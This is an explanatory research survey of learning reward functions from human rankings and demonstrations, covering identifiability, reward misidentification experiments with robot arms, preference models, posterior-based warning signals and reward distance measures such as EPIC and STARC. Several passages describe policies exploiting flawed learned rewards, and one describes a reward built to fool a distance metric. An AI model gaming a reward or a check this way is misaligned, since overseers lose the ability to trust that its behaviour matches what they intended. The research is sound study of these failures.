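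For example, suppose a car drives from its garage to a junction and then to its destination, with potentials 0, 5 and 0 and γ = 0.9. The first leg gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The second leg loses 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the complete trip has the same return as it would without shaping. But a video that stops at the junction leaves out the second leg, so its return is 4.5 higher, which could easily reverse its rank against another video. Rankings of such fragments can therefore reveal shaping that rankings of complete trips cannot.

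In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to the reward is a special case of shaping, with the same potential −b/(1 − γ) in every state. It's also the simplest kind of shaping that keeps a reward dependent on the current state alone. Shaping does this only if all the states that can follow a given state have the same potential.

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. The ambiguity it creates therefore does not matter if the inferred reward is only used to find a good policy for the same environment.

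### Perfect rankings reveal less than noisy ones

Skalse and colleagues compare several kinds of data in this way. The table covers their main results for unlimited data from one fixed environment.

| Data | What stays open | Can it change the best policy there? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for transitions that can't happen | No |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards for transitions the agent can't reach | No |
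| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | All of the above, scale, and in some environments the gaps between returns | Yes, where outcomes depend on chance |
| Error-free choices between gambles over trajectories | The same shaping, scale, and unreachable transitions | No |
| An expert's complete optimal policy | Every change that keeps the same actions optimal | No |

"Noisy" here means that mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a known β. Mistakes help because their frequency shows how far apart two returns are, while a perfect judge reveals only which is higher.

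The gaps between returns can change which route is best even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose trips A, B and C have returns of 3, 2 and 0 under one reward and 3, 1 and 0 under another, so both rewards rank them A, B, C. The car must choose between a safe route that always leads to B and a gamble that leads to A or C with equal chance. The gamble's average return is 1.5 under both rewards, so the safe route is better under the first reward, where B returns 2, and worse under the second, where B returns 1. Error-free rankings of the three trips cannot settle which route to take, however many are collected. Enough comparisons by a judge with β = 1 would settle it, because the judge would prefer B to C 88% of the time under the first reward and 73% under the second. One could also ask people directly whether they prefer B to an even chance of A or C.

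How precisely an error-free ranking determines the reward function depends on the environment. In some environments, comparisons of trajectory fragments determine every reward up to a common scale, while in others they determine little more than the order of the rewards. For complete trajectories, Skalse and colleagues prove that certain changes to the reward function never alter the ranking, but they do not identify all the changes that preserve it.

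I would not rely much on the advantage of noisy data in practice, because it depends on people making exactly the kind of mistakes the model assumes.

Skalse and colleagues also caution that many other kinds of error carry no such information about the gaps. Common ways of handling labels can also discard this information. The T-REX experiments, for instance, used a majority rule, so a vote of six to zero counted the same as a vote of four to two.

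### When the environment changes

The answers in the table's last column hold only while the agent stays in the environment where it learned. Rewards for transitions that can't happen there are harmless, but they may cause harm in an environment where those transitions can happen. For example, an undetermined reward for meeting a lone dog does no harm in a simulator where every dog has an owner, but it may do a lot of harm on a real road.

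Learning from demonstrations can also fail to determine the reward for each possible outcome of an action. Suppose that braking on a dry road stops the car nine times in ten and makes it skid once in ten. The expert's choices depend only on the average reward for braking, so rewards of 0 for both outcomes fit as well as 1 for stopping and −9 for skidding, or −1 for stopping and 9 for skidding. On a wet road where half of all attempts end in a skid, the averages for these three rewards are 0, −4 and +4. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if the reward depends on the next state, the learned reward for an action can have any average wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. Comparisons of trajectories largely avoid the problem, because stopping and skidding produce different trajectories, which people can rank.

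Changing the environment can also reduce ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao and colleagues (2021) learned a reward from two optimal policies for the same task with different discount factors (γ). A shaping term that cancels out at one value of γ generally doesn't at another, so the second policy can rule out rewards that fit the first.

### Several judges and several objectives

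So far β has been a known positive number, the same for everyone. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) instead estimate a separate reliability for each judge, which is negative for someone who systematically prefers the worse trajectory. This creates a new ambiguity because the probabilities depend only on the product of reliability and difference in return. A reliable judge with the intended weights (−2, −1) produces the same rankings as a judge with negative reliability and weights (2, 1).

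Hosseini and colleagues prove that, if enough comparisons overlap, the data determine the returns up to scale, an added constant and this change of sign. Changing the scale or adding a constant preserves the order of the trajectories, but changing the sign reverses it, so a policy trained on the result would learn to do what people want to avoid. To prevent this, they start with a reward of zero and equal trust in every judge, which lets the majority determine the sign. This method found the right sign in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable judges and one perverse one, but never found it with one reliable judge and three perverse ones.

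Drago and colleagues relax a different assumption, that a single number expresses everything a person wants. In their model, people may also answer that two trajectories are equally good or that they can't be compared, for instance because one is faster and the other safer. With two objectives, unlimited answers determine the reward for each, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives usually fit equally well. The sum of the objectives can still be identified in every case, so the learner can find the best policy for someone who weights them equally.

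### Do ten comparisons leave a thousandth of the set?

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues calculate that k random comparisons leave, in expectation, 1/2^k of the wrong reward functions, so ten would remove 99.9% of them. Mahmud and colleagues apply the same result to random pairs of explanations in the REVEALE paper.

The proof treats the candidates as a finite list and assumes many possible comparisons, each of which contradicts about half the list. It also assumes that very few candidates would fit all the comparisons. The repeated halving comes from assuming that the wrong candidates are spread evenly, so that each one conflicts with about the same number of comparisons.

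Some reward functions are easier to rule out than others. Every comparison contradicts the exact opposite of the true reward function, but hardly any contradict one that is almost the same as the true one. The first few comparisons therefore rule out the easy candidates, and those left are harder to rule out than average.

In two dimensions the correct figure is easy to calculate. Suppose the candidate weights point evenly in all directions, and each comparison is a random direction whose sign agrees with the true weights. A candidate at an angle θ from the true weights fails a comparison if the boundary line falls between the two, which has a probability of θ/180°. It survives k independent comparisons with probability (1 − θ/180°)^k. Writing u for θ/180°, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected share that remains is

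∫₀¹ (1 − u)^k du = 1/(k + 1)

After ten comparisons that is 1/11, or about 9%, rather than 0.1%. Removing 99.9% takes 999 comparisons instead of ten.

| Comparisons | Repeated halving | Two features | 64 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 25.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 17% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 9.1% | 0.13% |

The last column repeats the calculation for 64 features, the number in Bayesian REX, and the remaining share comes much closer to halving with each comparison. In a space with many dimensions, almost all directions are nearly at right angles to any given one. At first, almost every wrong candidate therefore has close to a one-half chance of failing each comparison, as the proof assumes. The match gets worse as the remaining candidates become closer to the true weights. After 100 comparisons, the remaining share is hundreds of millions of times larger than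 it would be under halving, though still tiny.

On average, random comparisons can't do better than halving the set of candidate reward functions each time. Each comparison rules out half of the original candidates, so the average chance of surviving one comparison is one half. The average of a k-th power is never smaller than the k-th power of the average, so the expected fraction of candidates left after k comparisons is at least (1/2)^k.

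The remaining rewards can also be far from the true one even when the comparisons have ruled out almost all the candidates. With two features, the weights that fit ten comparisons are on average 15 degrees away from the true weights. With 64 features, ten comparisons rule out more than 99.8% of the candidates, but the remaining weights are typically about 84 degrees away, almost as far as a random guess.

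Real comparisons are rarely random in this sense. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random half-spaces is infeasible in practice, and Mahmud and colleagues note that their explanations may not be random vectors. A learner that chooses its own questions can do better by looking for pairs that split the remaining candidates evenly, if such pairs exist. In the driving data, none remain after the first comparison, which removes half of the candidate weights. The later comparisons remove none.

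## What makes a learned reward go wrong, and does the learner's uncertainty show it?

When several reward functions fit the same rankings, a learner can choose a wrong one that still ranks new trajectories from the same source correctly, even though a policy trained on it does badly under the true reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this reward misidentification. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, they deliberately produced it in simulation and varied its possible causes one at a time.

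Their three main tasks involve robot arms. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to train an expert policy. They then recorded 324 runs in which the expert took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time, and ranked all 52,326 pairs of runs by true return. They trained a small neural network on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss to learn a reward, then used a standard algorithm to train a new policy on that reward for a million steps.

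| Task | Test pairs in the right order | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned return of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45 and 3 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 17 and 10 |

The last column shows that the learned reward is at fault, not the policy training. In all three tasks the reward gives the bad policy a higher return than the good one, so a better training algorithm would have made the behaviour worse. In a fourth task, with a simulated running robot, the same check showed that policy training had failed, because the reward learned from the largest dataset favoured the expert over the weak policy.

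A learned reward can rank test pairs accurately and still produce poor behaviour, because the test pairs and the trained policy cover different states. The test pairs come from the same noisy expert as the training pairs. Training a policy on the learned reward steers it towards the states where that reward is highest, and these may lie far outside the data.

### Features that occur together

In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses. The reward network also receives the joints' angles and speeds, which don't matter. In the training data, states with fast-moving joints happened to have slightly higher rewards, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. A policy trained on this learned reward folds the arm and spins it as fast as it can.

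A small weight does little harm as long as the feature stays in its usual range. Suppose the weight on speed is 0.01. If two recorded runs differ in speed by 5, their rewards differ by an extra 0.05, which rarely changes their order. At a speed of 1,000, the speed term adds 10 to the reward. The learned reward could therefore rank a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data and still give the folded, spinning arm the highest return.

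The pedestrian and the dog in the driving example always appear together, so even careful fitting could not separate them. The correlation in Reacher is much weaker. Removing the irrelevant features slightly improved accuracy on held-out pairs, which suggests that the data contained some evidence against them that the network hadn't fully used. Removing them also improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost linearly as Tien and colleagues added more of them back.

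*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion and compares it to a known problem with the game CoinRun. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. But those agents received the correct reward throughout. A policy can therefore pick up a spurious correlation even when its reward function is right, and testing the reward function alone wouldn't reveal it.

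### States missing from the data

The Feeding robot's mistake involves a feature that does matter, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. In nearly all recorded runs, the spoon approaches from the front, where moving it towards the back of the head also brings it closer to the mouth. The network could therefore fit the rankings by rewarding movement in that direction. The true reward depends on the spoon's distance from the mouth, so it falls once the spoon passes the mouth. The learned reward keeps rising, and the policy moves the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

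Removing irrelevant features didn't help here, because the network had learned the wrong role for a relevant feature. More data raised the success rate from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In Reacher and Itch Scratching, however, it never rose above 10%.

One possible remedy is to run the new policy, rank its runs, and train the reward and policy again. Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds, adding ten runs from the latest policy each time. The reward's test error stayed low, but the policy still performed poorly. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and each round updated the reward and the policy only briefly, so a more thorough version might still work.

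They also tried to keep the policy close to the data. They trained a second network to distinguish recorded states from those that a trained policy visits, and subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever this network detected a departure from the data. None of the penalties they tried helped. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy found states that the second network also misjudged.

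### Inputs the learner cannot see

In another Feeding experiment, the researchers hid where the food went from the reward model. The rankings still depended on it, because dropping food on the floor lowered a run's true return. In this comparison, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had all the relevant inputs, and 4% of the time when it lacked the food inputs. Without those inputs, the policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

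A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any inputs about the food, so the robot evidently doesn't need them to feed someone. But without them, the reward network can't learn from rankings that the task is about food. It instead put too much weight on the distance to the mouth, which was among its inputs, and on one of the joint angles, which has nothing to do with the task.

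A learned reward may go wrong even when the network has the right inputs. In Itch Scratching, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received all the measurements needed to work this out, but the policy still failed with more data, with a larger network and without irrelevant features. Performance improved dramatically when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred, but supplying such an input requires someone who already knows what matters.

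### Noisy rankings

The researchers also replaced the perfect judge with four imperfect ones. One made mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, with β = 1. Another gave less weight to the early part of each run, a third skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and the last reversed 10% of the rankings at random. The learned rewards still had high test accuracy, but the policies did much worse. Rewards learned from the Bradley-Terry judge and the one who skipped pairs had test accuracies at least as high as those learned from the perfect judge.

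The result for the Bradley-Terry judge is surprising because, according to the theory in the previous section, a learner can use mistakes of exactly this kind to infer how far apart two returns are. That theory assumes unlimited data. Here fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, and adding more pairs with the same share of errors appeared to make the policy worse.

Tien and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true reward using EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states and gives 0 for equivalent rewards. On the states in the training data, the reward learned from noisy rankings was closer to the true reward (0.136) than the one learned from perfect rankings (0.165). On the states that the trained policies visited, the order was reversed, with distances of 0.164 for noisy rankings and 0.130 for perfect ones. The differences are small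 and come from three training runs, but they fit the general pattern that a closer match on the training data doesn't imply a closer match on the states the policy visits.

### A wrong model of the ranker

All the methods so far assume that people rank trajectories by return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often judge the quality of the decisions instead. They describe two short clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

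Their alternative is to rank by regret, which measures how much a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If outcomes don't depend on chance,

regret = V(start) − [return of the clip + V(end)]

where V(s) is the best return achievable from state s onwards. Suppose a van loses one point per step and is ten steps from its goal, so V(start) = −10. If it takes two steps towards the goal, its regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. If it takes two steps away, its regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. Both clips have a return of −2, so a model based on return gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. With regret in its place, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first clip a 98% chance.

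Knox and colleagues tested the return and regret models on 1,812 choices by 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who had learned the rules of a simple delivery game. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the return model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses correspond to probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the typical choice. The regret model describes these people's choices better, but neither model predicts them well. The regret model assumes that people recognise the best move, and the researchers had deliberately made that hard in this game.

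The difference between the models mattered most when data were scarce. Both models always led to nearly optimal policies with about 180 choices or more, but the regret model did so more often with between 18 and 91. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to improve the return model's results, and without that part, its policy did worse than random driving.

If people rank by regret but the learner assumes they rank by return, the learner mistakes each step's negative regret for its reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this error. In an environment without chance, negative regret is the true reward with potential shaping, where V is the potential, so the best policy stays the same. Where chance matters, the regret of an action depends on how likely each outcome is, so a value for braking inferred on dry roads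 would include the risk of skidding on a dry road. The regret and return models agree if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, so comparing complete trips from a common starting point avoids much of the problem.

Neither model allows people to answer that two clips can't be compared. Drago and colleagues note that researchers usually attribute such answers to irrationality and discard them.

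Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify which wrong assumptions about people are harmless when learning from demonstrations. They consider a learner with unlimited data that looks for a reward under which its model of the person would produce the observed behaviour. They prove that the learned reward is reliably equivalent to the true reward only if the person behaves exactly as the model would for some reward equivalent to the true one. A wrong β meets this condition in the standard model of noisy choice, because someone with twice the assumed β acts just like someone with the assumed β and rewards twice as large.

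A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can learn the wrong reward. Suppose a person with γ = 0.7 chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 three steps later. The later reward is worth 2 × 0.7³ = 0.69 to them now, so they tend to take the first. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 explains this by giving the later reward a value of 0.71, since 0.71 × 0.99³ is also about 0.69. If both rewards were available immediately, the person would pick the reward of 2, but an agent with the learned reward would pick the reward of 1.

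In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure how large such errors can be and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large ones. This result is about guarantees, so it doesn't show how often real people cause errors of that size. They also doubt that any model of human behaviour will be entirely accurate.

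### Can the posterior raise the alarm?

The networks in these experiments returned a single reward function and no measure of doubt. A posterior might do better, because a policy that exploits a gap in the data should score well under some of the remaining rewards and badly under others. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* turns this idea into a warning signal for Bayesian REX:

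1. Run the policy and record its average feature counts, one total for each of the 64 features.
2. Multiply these counts by each of 200,000 weight vectors sampled from the posterior, which gives 200,000 possible returns.
3. Sort the returns and take the 5th percentile.

If the posterior is right, the policy's true return is at least this high with 95% probability. The calculation takes little compute because the policy has to run only once for all the sampled rewards. The paper applied it to policies trained on the true score for different lengths of time, and to one that never does anything.

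| Game and policy | True score | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, least trained | 481 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Beam Rider, most trained | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout, least trained | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Breakout, most trained | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
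| Breakout, does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |

In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the policy that does nothing has the highest mean predicted return. It collects only about 0.001 points per step but survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. The most trained policy collects about 0.019 points per step but lasts only 2,965 steps. Disagreement between the sampled reward functions also accumulates over a long run, and the do-nothing policy's 5th percentile return of −1,557 clearly shows that its high mean is unreliable.

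In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the same bound is misleading. The best policy by far gets −370, the lowest bound of any policy in the game, while the policy that never releases the ball gets 1.0, higher than the least trained player. The mean ranks the best policy first but the idle one second.

The best of the twelve ranked runs in Breakout scored 32, so none cleared the upper rows of bricks. The rankings can't rule out that only the lower bricks are worth hitting, and the best policy might score very badly under such a reward. A very low bound therefore indicates unfamiliar behaviour, which may be very good or very bad. A bound that looks harmless doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, as the idle policy shows.

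The researchers corrected both errors by ranking one new run of the best policy above the original twelve runs and one new run of the idle policy below them. The 5th percentile rose from −370 to 289 for the best policy and fell from 1.0 to −13.5 for the idle one. The posterior can indicate which behaviour a person should look at, but the person still has to judge which run is better.

The bound worked better on human players in Beam Rider, whose runs all lasted 1,000 steps. It ranked a good player first, then a bad one, then one who only pretended to play, and finally one who flew into enemy fire. It also gave a sensible order in Enduro, but even the good player there had a 5th percentile of −113, so a bound below zero does not prove bad behaviour.

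### When the posterior is wrongly confident

A posterior can also be narrow without good evidence. In the driving example, adding more copies of the same ranked pair concentrates the posterior around equal weights. After 100 copies, with β = 1 and weight vectors of length 1, the probability that the weight on dogs is below −0.46 is about 95%. The intended weight is −0.45, just outside that range, so the intended reward is nearly ruled out even though the data never include a dog on its own.

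Hidden inputs cause a different problem. If the reward model can't represent spilled food, every sampled reward ignores it, so agreement among the samples isn't evidence that the reward is correct. If the model of the ranker is wrong, more data can narrow the posterior around the wrong answer. In the example with the two discount factors, a thousand more choices would make the learner more certain that the later reward is worth 0.71.

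### Can a learner tell when it has seen enough?

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the posterior to decide when a robot can stop asking for demonstrations. They measure how far the robot's policy falls short of the best one on a scale where 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random actions. The robot calculates this loss under every sampled reward, sorts the results from lowest to highest, and stops when the 95th percentile is below a threshold the user chooses, such as 0.3. To allow for the limited number of samples, it uses a slightly higher, more cautious value, roughly the 961st of 1,000 instead of the 950th.

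In a small grid world, the bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. Earlier guarantees needed far more demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues calculate that Abbeel and Ng's would require about 1.6 million for a threshold of 0.1.

They also compared the method with two simpler stopping rules. One stops when the policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations in a row. It was much less accurate at recognising when the policy was good enough, because the policy may stay the same only because recent demonstrations were all alike, as in the driving data. The other checks the policy against held-out demonstrations. It was about as accurate as the posterior method but required more demonstrations. The posterior method rarely stopped too early until about 20% of the demonstrations were bad.

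Eleven people then taught a simulated robot in a grid world. With the posterior method, they had to demonstrate what to do in 22% of the states, compared with 45% and 64% for the simpler rules. They also rated the posterior method's policies slightly higher, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant.

These tests favoured the method because the simulated demonstrations started from states chosen at random across the whole environment, which made large gaps like the one behind the patient's head unlikely. Trinh and colleagues also assume that the robot and the person use the same features. A feeding robot that can't see the food could satisfy the stopping rule and keep spilling it.

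## When does a learned reward count as matching the intended one?

In the experiments by Tien and colleagues, a reward could rank nearly all test pairs correctly and still train a policy that failed. Anyone who tests a reward therefore has to decide first what counts as a match. The main candidates, roughly from the strictest to the loosest, are:

- The learned reward gives every state the same number as the intended one.
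- The two differ only by a positive scale factor and potential shaping, which leave the best policies unchanged in every environment.
- In the environment at hand, both put all policies in the same order.
- Every policy that is optimal under the learned reward is also optimal under the intended one.
- From every state s, the agent's policy π earns at most ε less than the best possible policy, measured by the intended reward: V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε. Brown, Schneider and colleagues call this ε-value alignment in *Value Alignment Verification* (2021).
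- The learned reward correctly ranks trajectories that the learner didn't train on.

The following example shows where these standards give different results. Suppose a delivery car chooses between roads A, B and C once a day. Road B is equally likely to be dry or wet, and the car can't detect which in advance. The intended reward is 3 for a trip on A, 2 for a trip on B whether it is dry or wet, and 0 for a trip on C. The held-out data include trips on A and B but none on C.

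| A | B, dry | B, wet | C | Strictest standard met | Ranks held-out trips correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Equal numbers | Yes |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 1 | Equal up to scale and shaping | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Same order over all policies | No |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Same best policy | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Loss of at most 1 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 | Held-out ranking only | Yes |

The reward (3, 4, 0, 0) gives road B the right average only when half the days are dry. In a desert, the car would take B instead of A. With the reward (3, 0, 0, 2), the car takes the best road, A, but if A closes, it takes C, the worst one.

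The reward (2, 3, 3, 0) leads to a loss of one point per trip. Whether that is acceptable depends on ε, which means little until someone fixes the scale of the intended reward, because doubling that reward doubles the loss. The words "from every state" also matter, because a policy that loses nothing from 99 starting states and 50 points from the hundredth has an average loss of only 0.5.

The last column doesn't follow the order of the rows. The reward (3, 2, 2, 9) ranks every held-out trip correctly but leads to the car taking the worst road. The reward (3, 4, 0, 0) orders all policies correctly but ranks a dry trip on B above a trip on A. This can happen because a ranking compares single trips, while the value of a policy is an average over the weather. Ranking held-out trips correctly is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good behaviour.

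### Distances between reward functions

Most learned rewards match the intended one only approximately, so researchers also want to measure how far apart the two are. Comparing their values directly works badly. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that a reward and a scaled-up copy of it can be arbitrarily far apart, although they order all policies identically. A reward whose values are all near zero is also close to its negative, which orders policies in reverse.

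Researchers usually convert the learned and intended rewards to a standard form before comparing them. The resulting distance is a pseudometric, meaning that it can be zero for two reward functions that assign different values, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains.

**EPIC.** The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), first removes potential shaping by replacing R(s, a, s′) with

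R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is the average over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers R(s, a, s′) and the subtracted term R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The other terms do the same for s′ and for added constants. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which also removes differences in scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The distances of 0.130 to 0.165 that Tien and colleagues measured correspond to correlations of about 0.95 to 0.97, even though those rewards trained poor policies.

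Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal under the learned reward has a regret, or loss of intended return, of at most

16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the size of the intended reward. K is the largest ratio, over all transitions, between how often the optimal policies visit a transition and how often it appears in the comparison data. The bound holds even in a new environment if the data cover the transitions the policies visit there, but it can be very loose. With ten states, four actions and uniform data, K can reach 400. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is then up to 640,000 times the distance. A policy's return can fall at most 200 below the optimum here, so in this worst case the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.0003.

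In practice, EPIC predicts performance better than the bound suggests. In a maze task, a reward learned from preferences had an EPIC distance of 0.069 from the true reward, and its policy scored −5.6, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. A reward learned by an IRL method had a distance of 0.57, and its policy scored −27. The gap persisted when the researchers moved the maze's wall.

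They also built a reward called Mirage to defeat the measure. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its measured distance from the true reward was 0.017 on data from random exploration and 0.00005 on an expert's data, yet the policy trained on it scored −30. The distance rose to 0.397 only on data from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which reached that spot more often.

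EPIC pairs states at random, so it also evaluates the reward on impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room, where a learned network's output is arbitrary. To address this, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws the next states from a model of the environment. DARD removes the same differences as EPIC but evaluates the reward only on transitions that are possible or nearly so.

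In a simulated robot-arm task, a reward learned from preferences was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC than one fitted directly to the true reward's values (0.165 against 0.182), although their policies scored 33 and 82 respectively. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050. However, Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD is sensitive to noise where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward. They also assume that the environment stays much the same after training, and they give no bound on regret.

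**STARC.** Standardised Reward Comparison removes one more difference, the way a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action. One version replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

The average is now over the next states S′ that can follow action a, and V^π is the return of any fixed policy π, such as a random one. STARC then divides each converted reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way.

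Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the intended return lost by relying on the learned reward. If the learned reward gives policy 2 at least as high a return as policy 1, switching from 1 to 2 loses at most a constant times the STARC distance between the two rewards, as a share of the gap in intended return between the best and worst policies. For some such pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the distance. EPIC has no such lower bound, and its upper bound depends on the size of the reward, which can be huge even when that gap is small. EPIC's bound can therefore allow a loss of most of the gap, such as one point out of 1.1.

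In the road example, with a random π and Euclidean length as the measure of size, STARC distances range from 0 to 2. The rewards (7, 5, 5, 1) and (3, 4, 0, 0) both have distance 0. The second-best road scores highest under (2, 3, 3, 0), which has distance 0.65, and the best road scores highest under (3, 0, 0, 2), which has distance 1.31. STARC accounts for every pair of policies, and choosing C over B loses two points, whereas choosing B over A loses one. Which of these last two rewards is better depends on how likely road A is to close.

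Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. In larger environments, the distances must be estimated from samples, which adds noise. In a simulated arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 when it should have been 0, though the wrong rewards were all farther from the true one.

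All three distances require the intended reward, so they are useful mainly in benchmarks where researchers know it. For other cases, Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a stand-in reward from a very large dataset and comparing other rewards with it, or comparing rewards learned by different methods and putting more trust in those that agree. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods share their data, because every driving reward learned from data without a lone dog could have the same gap.

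### A score without the intended reward

Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, propose a score that needs neither the intended reward nor reinforcement learning. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) starts from pairs of trajectories, one preferred and one rejected, with the same starting state:

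1. From the preferred trajectories, estimate how much return each action would bring if an expert took over afterwards.
2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Make actions with high estimates more likely and those with low estimates less likely. Repeat this to obtain a series of policies, each supposedly better than the last.
4. Run every policy from the starting states and add up the candidate reward along the way.
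5. Compare the resulting order with the order in which the policies arose, using Spearman's rank correlation. A score of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

The method still trains policies by imitation, but only once, however many candidate rewards there are to check.

Wang and colleagues prove that each policy in the series improves on the previous one if the estimates in step 1 are exact. They assume that all preferred trajectories come from a single expert who is optimal under the intended reward, which is an assumption that learning from rankings was meant to avoid. Exact estimates would also determine the reward itself, since the reward for an action equals its value minus the discounted value of what follows. If the demonstrations don't determine the reward, they therefore can't determine these estimates either, which weakens the guarantee considerably.

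Wang and colleagues tested five hand-made rewards in a grid world where the agent fetches a key and opens a door, and in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

| Reward | PPAC, grid world | PPAC, HalfCheetah | Pairwise score, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| True reward with shaping | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1 |
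| Constant or random | −0.94 | −0.93 | −1 |

The pairwise score, an earlier measure, checks only whether a reward ranks the better side of each comparison higher. It missed both bonuses, but PPAC detected them because its series contains policies of intermediate quality. A variant that made its series by adding noise, as D-REX does, ordered the rewards correctly in HalfCheetah but not in the grid world.

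These conditions suited PPAC. The preferred trajectories came from policies trained on the true reward until they performed well, and none of the five rewards was learned from data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is meaningful only for the situations the trajectories cover.

### Why held-out accuracy guarantees so little

A ranking test has the same limit, which Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) state precisely in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Suppose a bad policy visits only states and actions that make up less than a fraction ε of the data. Then some learned reward makes that policy optimal even though its average error, relative to the range of the true reward, is at most ε.

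The proof constructs such a reward by keeping the true reward everywhere except along the bad policy's path, where it assigns the highest possible reward. No policy can then earn more than the bad one, and the constructed reward differs from the true one on less than a fraction ε of the data. The same construction works for rankings. If 1% of held-out trajectories pass through the altered states, at most about 2% of random pairs include such a trajectory, so the reward still ranks at least 98% of pairs correctly.

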